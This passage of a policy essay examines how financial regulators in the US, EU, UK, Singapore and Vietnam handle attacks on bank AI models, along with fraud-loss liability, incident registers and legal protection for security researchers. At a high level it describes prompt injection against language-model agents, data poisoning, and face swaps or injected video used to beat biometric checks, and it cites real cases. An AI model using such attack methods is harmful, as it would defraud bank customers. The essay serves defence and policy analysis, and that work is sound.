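A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The agencies call these technologies novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore covers a bank's use of a random forest to score payments but not its use of a language model to read the same payments, even though the language model also exposes the bank to prompt injection.

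The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded systems remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion on the grounds that the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the answers themselves.

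The second view is more persuasive for security. The agencies could have left the details open and still told banks to test whether outside text can make an agent break its rules. The need for such tests may grow, since the OCC anticipated in its spring 2026 risk report that banks might use such systems for more material financial decisions. The report does list data poisoning among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

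### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that partly fills the gap. It helps examiners assess how banks use AI in work such as lending, payments and fraud detection. Following an executive order published in October, the agency uses "Super Intelligence" for what it previously called AI, including the technology's future promise. The term can cover an ordinary credit model and does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers simpler models.

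The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible way to rank the targets of an attack, because the attacker's gain depends on what the system can do.

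According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's security controls may cover the integrity of data and models, who has access, and recovery after an incident. The bank may also treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could do damage. This supports the design described earlier, in which a trading agent proposes a trade and ordinary software checks it before release. The bank's plans may also cover outside agents that use its channels, such as a customer's AI assistant.

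The OCC sets no new expectations for banks in this framework and does not expect them to assess themselves against it. A bank that knows what examiners may ask still has some reason to prepare answers. The pressure to do so depends on what examiners can do about a bad answer. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation.

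These standards could make it difficult for examiners to act before an attack. If a bank has never tested its face check against injected video but has not yet lost money, an examiner might treat the gap as a serious financial risk or merely as a missing test report. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop the limits, fearing they will obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

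### Treasury's 230 control objectives

The US Treasury took a more detailed approach in February 2026. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes a framework with 230 control objectives and a questionnaire about a firm's use of AI. A partnership of public bodies and industry groups developed the framework from NIST's general AI risk framework of 2023, which is voluntary and lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft as common security concerns.

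Treasury's framework groups the objectives by how far a firm has adopted AI. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* notes that banks can therefore skip controls that do not yet apply to them. This saves work, but the amount of AI a bank uses is a poor measure of its exposure to attack. A small bank whose only AI is a face check rented from a vendor could still let an impostor open an account. Such a bank should look first at what that system can approve.

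### International and Asian guidance

The FSB's draft report, published for consultation in June 2026, covers attacks on models more fully than the US model-risk guidance. It describes poisoning, evasion, model extraction and prompt injection, and refers firms to NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Its eleventh "sound practice" is to manage AI-related cyber risks, including them in tests and exercises and sharing information where appropriate. The report suggests "red teaming", in which testers play the attacker, to check for weaknesses such as prompt injection and model inversion.

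The FSB's definition of evasion is too narrow for banks, however. It describes small, hard-to-detect changes to the input, which covers an altered selfie but not a thief's choice of an ordinary-looking payment amount. One of the FSB's case studies describes a British exercise scenario in which an attacker uses AI to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts. This attack uses AI rather than targeting it, so a firm could rehearse it without testing its own models.

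The FSB calls its twelve practices a menu, not an international standard, and its decisions are not binding. Smaller firms can choose or modify the practices relevant to them. When a bank buys an AI system, the report recommends that it ask the supplier for standard disclosures and, if the answers are incomplete, add controls such as extra tests or closer human oversight. If the risk can't be reduced to an acceptable level, the bank may decide not to use the product.

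The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would require financial firms to keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and apply controls in proportion to that rating, including for cybersecurity. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk. A Singaporean bank therefore has a stronger reason to follow such guidelines than an American bank does to follow the April 2026 model-risk guidance.

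### Vietnam's compulsory face checks

Since 1 July 2024, Vietnam's central bank has required a biometric check, usually of the face, when a customer sends more than 10 million dong (about $380) in one online transfer or more than 20 million dong in a day. The customer's bank compares the customer with biometric data from a reliable source, such as the chip in the national identity card.

Under the rule, a thief who has a customer's password and one-time codes but cannot fake the customer's face can take only about $760 a day. The central bank reported that fraud cases in August 2024 were about half the monthly average for the first seven months of the year. That is encouraging, but a single month is weak evidence, and some thieves may have adapted soon afterward.

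The same rule makes a convincing fake face more valuable to thieves. A thief with the password and a working fake can take all the money in a $5,000 account at once, about $4,240 more than with the password alone. Before the rule, the fake would have added nothing at a bank that did not check faces. Because every bank must now use biometrics, a method that defeats a widely used product can also work at many banks.

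In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described malicious phone apps in Thailand and Vietnam that collected face videos and identity documents. Thailand had already introduced face checks for larger transfers, and Group-IB suspected that the thieves used the videos to make face swaps. In 2025 Vietnamese police arrested members of a group accused of using AI-generated faces to pass banks' checks and launder about 1 trillion dong ($38 million).

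These cases show that the rule shifted attacks towards faces, which customers cannot replace after a theft. The rule may still have done more good than harm, since the thieves might have stolen more without it. EU payment law gives banks more choice. It generally requires two independent proofs from different categories: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a face. A bank that loses confidence in its face check can switch to a PIN and a cryptographic key without waiting for a new law.

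### Specific rules or general principles

The instruments differ in both force and detail:

| Instrument | Force | Treatment of attacks on models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 | Lists the main types, but exempts face verification and fraud detection |
| DORA | Binding | Covers the systems, with no specific provision on these attacks |
| US model-risk guidance | Supervisory, without criticism for non-compliance | None |
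| OCC framework | Aid for examiners | Integrity of data and models, agents' permissions |
| Treasury framework | Voluntary | Builds on a NIST framework that mentions them |
| FSB report | Voluntary, in draft | Describes the main types and suggests tests |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory, as proposed | Cybersecurity among the controls |
| Vietnam's transfer rule | Binding | Makes a biometric check compulsory |

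Specific rules are clearer than general ones. A Vietnamese bank and its supervisor can easily establish whether the bank checks a face before a transfer of 11 million dong. A US bank must decide for itself what model testing "commensurate with model complexity and materiality" means, and two honest banks could reach very different answers. Article 15 falls in between, because a provider knows which attacks to consider but not how many are allowed to succeed.

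A precise rule helps only if it measures the right thing. A bank may do no more than meet the letter of a rule, even if its face check accepts a new kind of fake. NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, for example, does not limit how often a face swap succeeds.

General principles stay useful longer than rules that require a particular technique. The 2011 guidance lasted fifteen years, and its advice to test models and challenge their assumptions is still sound. A required technique may stay in use after attackers have learned to defeat it. For example, the FSB suggests that banks consider active liveness detection against deepfakes, although live face animation has already made it less effective. The suggestion does little harm while it is voluntary, because banks can choose another defence, but a binding law could oblige them to keep paying for a weak one.

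Lawmakers can partly avoid outdated rules by setting the duty in law and leaving the method to a standard that experts update. A law might require a bank to run current attacks once a year against every system that can open an account or release money, and to correct serious weaknesses. The standard would list the attacks. The AI Act takes a similar approach, and its postponement shows the main disadvantage, which is that the duty may be delayed until the standard is ready.

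Detailed requirements cost small banks more per customer. Suppose a bank needs 20 hours to assess and document each of Treasury's 230 control objectives, at $80 an hour. The work would take 4,600 hours and cost $368,000, which is less than 2 cents per customer for a bank with 20 million customers but $3.68 for one with 100,000. These figures are an upper limit under the invented assumptions, because a bank at an early stage of AI adoption would have fewer objectives to meet.

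Exempting small banks has a drawback too, because a thief gains as much from a $5,000 account at a small bank as at a large one, and may prefer whichever bank has the weaker check. Since many small banks rent their face checks and fraud models, it would often be cheaper to require the suppliers to do the testing. One test could then serve hundreds of banks, while each bank remained responsible for its own thresholds and for how it responds to alarms.

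The evidence that supervision changes practice is thin. Uptake of voluntary measures can be low. The US has more than 4,000 banks, but American Banker reports that nearly 50 financial institutions used a cybersecurity profile that condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations. Those users may include many of the largest banks, so their share of deposits could be much larger than their share of banks. Binding duties do not guarantee good security either, since ABN AMRO's legal duty to verify its customers did not prevent the fraud there.

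Vietnam's rule changed what banks do because compliance was compulsory and easy to check. Banks rarely publish how often attacks succeed, so it is much harder to establish whether a broader duty to resist attacks would reduce losses. A supervisor could learn more by requiring tests at half its banks a year before the rest and comparing the two groups' losses per account. However, criminals might move to the banks not yet tested, which would make the tests look more effective than they were.

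## Who bears the loss, and who must report the attack

A liability rule makes a bank pay for the fraud it fails to stop and lets it choose its own controls. The usual argument for this is that a bank bearing only part of the loss will spend too little on prevention.

### How the bank's share changes its spending

Suppose thieves would take $10 million a year from an invented bank's customers if the bank did nothing. The bank can add four controls, one after another:

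| Control | Yearly cost | Fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on payments to new payees | $0.5 million | $4 million |
| Better liveness detection | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Calls about risky payments | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Staff review of every new device | $1 million | $0.5 million |

A bank that looks only at its own costs will buy a control if its share of the prevented fraud losses is worth more than the price. If the bank bears 20% of the losses, better liveness detection would save it $0.5 million, half the price of the control.

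| Bank's share of losses | Controls bought | Cost of controls | Remaining fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Limits | $0.5 million | $6 million | $6.5 million |
| 50% | Limits, liveness | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| 100% | Limits, liveness, calls | $2.5 million | $2 million | $4.5 million |

Full liability gives the lowest total. The bank still declines to review every device, and is right to do so because the review costs more than it saves. In *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes & Detection*, Kurshan, Mehta and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in practice but give no figures. They write that retail banks, whose profits suffer directly from fraud, have adopted AI detection much more than investment managers, some of which still use outdated rules.

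One objection to full liability is that customers who expect a refund will take less care. In the example, full liability loses its advantage over a 50% share if carelessness adds more than $0.5 million of fraud. But customers can do little to stop a thief from imitating their faces, so the objection applies mainly to transfers that customers make themselves.

A bank with full liability may also refuse too many genuine payments. Suppose blocking a $500 payment costs the bank $1 in fees and causes an honest customer $5 worth of trouble. A bank that bears the whole loss will block any payment with more than a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent. At that threshold, it blocks about 500 payments for each fraud it stops. If it also had to count the customer's trouble, it would block only above 1.2%. A bank that bears 20% of the loss would block above 1%, which is closer to the right threshold. Full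 liability therefore works better if the bank also has to compensate customers for unreasonable refusals.

Banks can pass the cost on in higher prices. Raising the example bank's share of fraud losses from 20% to 100% adds $2.8 million to its costs, or $2.80 for each of a million customers, but saves those customers an average of $4.80 each. This works like compulsory insurance, with the usual drawback that careful customers pay for careless ones.

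### Four sets of rules

Payment law generally distinguishes payments that a thief makes, for example by using a deepfake to pass the bank's face check, from payments that customers make because they were deceived, for example by a cloned voice.

| Rules | A deepfake passes the bank's face check | The customer is persuaded to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The bank | Usually the sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 |
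| Singapore | Depends on who was at fault | Usually the customer |
| EU, new rules | The bank | The bank, if the fraudster posed as the bank; otherwise usually the customer |
| United States, consumer accounts | The bank, apart from a small sum in some cases | Usually the customer |

British banks must refund unauthorised payments unless the customer was dishonest or grossly negligent. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, customers get a full refund in more than 98% of such cases. Since October 2024, banks must also refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international transfers and transfers between accounts at the same bank, according to the consumer group Which? (2026).

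Making the receiving bank pay half the loss gives it a direct financial reason to improve its face checks at account opening. If a fraudster opens an account with a face swap and collects £40,000 from scam victims, the bank that opened the account owes £20,000, even if none of its own customers lost money. The same incentive would apply to a bank in the position of ABN AMRO, where one man opened dozens of accounts with doctored selfies.

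Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework followed a wave of phishing in which about 800 customers of the bank OCBC lost S$13.7 million. It took effect in December 2024 as a set of guidelines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), and gives banks and telecoms companies specific duties. Banks must, for example, send instant alerts and hold payments that rapidly empty a large account. A bank that fails in a duty bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company bears the loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears it, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023).

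These duties do not cover the accuracy of the face check, so a bank could meet all of them with a check that accepts obvious fakes. The framework also covers only phishing, not scams that use malicious software, as Deloitte notes. For other unauthorised payments, separate guidelines divide the loss mainly by whether the bank or the customer was careless.

A European Parliament committee approved the EU's new Payment Services Regulation in May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026), but its rules do not apply yet. Under the deal described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank is liable for the full amount if a fraudster starts or alters a payment. If someone posing as a bank employee tricks a customer into paying, the bank must also refund the customer, provided the customer reports the fraud to the bank and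 the police. Freshfields, a law firm, adds that a bank may delay a refund for an unauthorised payment by up to 15 business days if it has good reason to suspect the payer of fraud.

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days loses at most $50, but one who doesn't report a theft shown on their statement within 60 days can lose everything taken after that period. The Act does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer was tricked into making it. Business accounts follow different rules, and a company may have to bear the loss from a deepfake that passes the bank's security check if the check was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith.

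British and future EU rules therefore both generally entitle the victim to a refund when a cloned voice imitates a bank employee. If the voice imitates the victim's daughter, only the British rule applies.

Customers may also struggle to show that a deepfake was involved, because the bank's records contain a successful face match. British, EU and US law put the burden of proof largely on the bank, but a bank that trusts its software may still refuse a customer's initial claim. Banks should have to keep the selfie and the scores long enough for an outside expert to examine them.

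### What the British figures show

UK Finance (2026) published the figures for 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026:

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised fraud | £576.4 million (up 19%) | £316 million (up 22%) |
| Share returned to victims | 61% | 65% |
| Unauthorised fraud | £703.4 million (down 5%) | £343.5 million (down 2%) |

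On these figures, compulsory refunds have not reduced authorised fraud, but Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned to assess its own rule, reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that losses from domestic scams were 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule.

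That explanation weakens with time, because claims closed in 2026 are more likely to concern payments made under the rule. PSR (2026) reports that refunds under the scheme reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total so far. Banks refunded 89% of eligible losses, a typical share, so the eligible losses in closed claims were also rising. Some of these claims may have been made in 2025 and taken a long time to close, but the early fall in fraud may not have lasted.

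Frontier's best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam payments, which had the most to lose from the new 50% share, cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with an unusually bad year often improve anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no untreated group for comparison. But the worst firms started with rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, a gap too large to be mostly bad luck.

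Some of the fraud may have moved to international scams, which the rule does not cover. Losses from these rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier puts the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after the banks' extra costs. If the rule caused the whole international increase, and also prevented an estimated £18 million of scams that victims have yet to report, the range becomes −£4 million to £8 million.

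There is little sign so far that customers have become careless. Banks rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, but they told Frontier that this ground is hard to use, so the figure reflects banks' decisions more than customers' behaviour. In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, so it could not have made the rest careless. Frontier also found more obstacles for some risky payments but little evidence of wider harm. Costs were spread unevenly across firms, however, and at one firm the increase in refunds equalled 2.6% of revenue.

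None of these figures isolates attacks on face checks. The nearest category is remote banking fraud, in which a thief gets into an account online, by phone or through an app. Losses from this fraud fell 27% in 2025 to £104.4 million, although the number of cases rose 11%. Banks already had to refund these thefts before October 2024, so the new rule cannot directly explain the fall in losses.

### Should the supplier of the face check pay?

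A company that rents face-check software to a bank often knows far more than the bank about the software's weaknesses. But the bank normally has to reimburse the customer, whoever built the software. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that new Singaporean guidelines likewise hold financial firms accountable for AI that third parties develop or run.

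The bank can try to recover the money under its contract, but software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at a year's fees. Under that cap, a supplier paid $300,000 a year would owe at most 10% of a $3 million loss from a new face swap, so it has the same weak incentive as the bank with the 20% share. A large bank can negotiate a higher cap, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

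Product-liability law fills little of this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for purely financial losses. Banks cannot claim under it. US courts also generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. The new EU payment rules cover certain technical service providers for the first time, according to PwC Legal. The European Commission originally proposed making these providers liable for failing to supply what two-factor authentication requires, a narrower duty than stopping a convincing fake.

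Suppliers should bear more of the loss where they control the risk. A contract could make the supplier pay when the software accepts a kind of fake that its certificate covers, or one that another client reported more than a month earlier. The bank would pay if it had loosened the threshold. Unlimited liability would go too far, because one new fake can defeat a hundred banks at once. If each bank lost $3 million, the supplier would owe $300 million and would probably go bankrupt before paying most of it. A higher cap backed by compulsory insurance would be more useful to the banks.

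### Alerts, taxonomies and case studies

US banks must report suspicious transactions, generally of $5,000 or more, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In November 2024 FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes and asked banks to include a set key term in any related report, so that it could find them. Its warning signs include:

- a photo that does not fit the customer's stated age, or that matches an online gallery of AI-made faces
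- a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check, or repeated "technical problems" that lead the customer to ask for another method
- a device or location that does not fit the identity documents
- a new account that quickly sends money to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges

No single sign proves fraud. The key term also covers deepfakes that deceived employees, so a count of the reports would not show how often software failed. The standard form also doesn't include questions about the product's version, its threshold, or whether the fake came in through the camera. Banks must keep the reports secret, so the supplier of the software that failed may never learn of them.

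FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) gives financial firms a shared vocabulary and links each threat to possible controls. It lists categories of threat rather than reported incidents. It focuses on generative AI and classes deepfakes as attacks that use AI, although a deepfake shown to a face check is also an attack on AI. It lists invented answers and biased output alongside poisoning and model theft, so a bank that used this list to count "AI threats" would include accidents as well as attacks.

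ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the research organisation MITRE, breaks attacks on AI into steps and illustrates them with case studies. In one case, two people in China fed manipulated video into a tax authority's facial recognition check and used the access to issue false invoices, collecting $77 million. In another, a man got past ID.me's identity check with wigs and forged licences and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. A bank can use such cases to plan a test because they show what the attacker needed at each stage. They can't be used to estimate how common the attacks are, since the collection depends on what people publish and includes researchers' exercises as well as crimes.

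### Why so few attacks enter the records

When a customer reports a theft in which someone used a fake face to log in, staff record it as a stolen account or an unauthorised payment, because those categories determine the refund. UK Finance's statistics classify fraud by payment method and by the story told to the victim, and have no category for attacks on AI models. The EU's DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, but a few logins with fake faces among millions of real ones may not meet its thresholds.

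Banks also hesitate to share what they find. A fake selfie of a customer shows that customer's face, and EU law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. Sharing a description of the attack or a digital fingerprint of the video file is easier to justify than sharing the face. Sharing suspicions can hurt innocent people, because every bank may refuse them after one false alarm. Members of Singapore's parliament raised the risk of wrongly suspended accounts when they debated a law that lets police order banks and telecoms companies to share information (CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026)).

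Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing information about attacks than many banks may think. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause concern, though an agreement to boycott a supplier or reject a class of customers could be illegal.

Embarrassment probably matters more, since a bank that admits its face check failed may lose customers and attract other thieves. The liability rule can discourage reporting further. Where the bank pays only if it was at fault, as in Singapore, an honest incident report may become evidence against it. A bank that must refund the customer regardless of fault has less to lose by reporting.

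A central system could detect patterns without waiting for banks to report them voluntarily. The Monetary Authority of Singapore will begin a study in early 2027 for an AI system that looks for scams across banks, according to *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026). Such a system would be an attractive target for poisoning and evasion.

### An incident register

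The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed in 2024 that the government set up a reporting system for AI incidents. A US Senate bill from the same year would have created a voluntary database of AI security incidents, including near misses, but Congress did not pass it.

A useful entry in a register of attacks on banks would record the system attacked, the product's version, how the fake got in, whether it changed the decision, how the bank noticed and how much money it lost. If each of 20 banks sees three selfies with the same odd flaw, none may investigate, but the register would show all 60. The supervisor could then warn the supplier and the other banks within days, and publish only totals by type of attack.

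A bank that reports 50 attacks may have better detection than one that reports five, so the register should also record how many checks each bank ran and how it looked for fakes. Ranking banks by their totals would make those that search most thoroughly look worst. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A bank register could likewise bar supervisors from fining a bank on the basis of a prompt report, without changing customers' right to a refund.

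### Protection for researchers

Outside researchers could find weaknesses before criminals do, but testing a bank's live systems can look like a crime. Showing a fake face to a real account-opening check may break computer-misuse law, fraud law and the bank's terms of use. This may be one reason so few published attacks on face, credit and fraud models involve a system in use at a bank.

The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting. Portugal went further in 2025 and exempted such research from punishment under its cybercrime law, on conditions that include prompt reporting of the weakness. In 2024, a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their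 accounts.

A safe harbour for tests of banks would need narrower conditions. Researchers could use only their own accounts and faces, or those of people who had consented, and would have to stop once a fake succeeded. They would report the weakness to the bank and the supplier, then wait a fixed period, such as 90 days, before publishing it without working instructions for the attack. Criminals might claim to be researchers after getting caught, so the law could require testers to register a plan with the supervisor beforehand. The supervisor need not tell the bank's fraud team, because the test should also measure how the team reacts.
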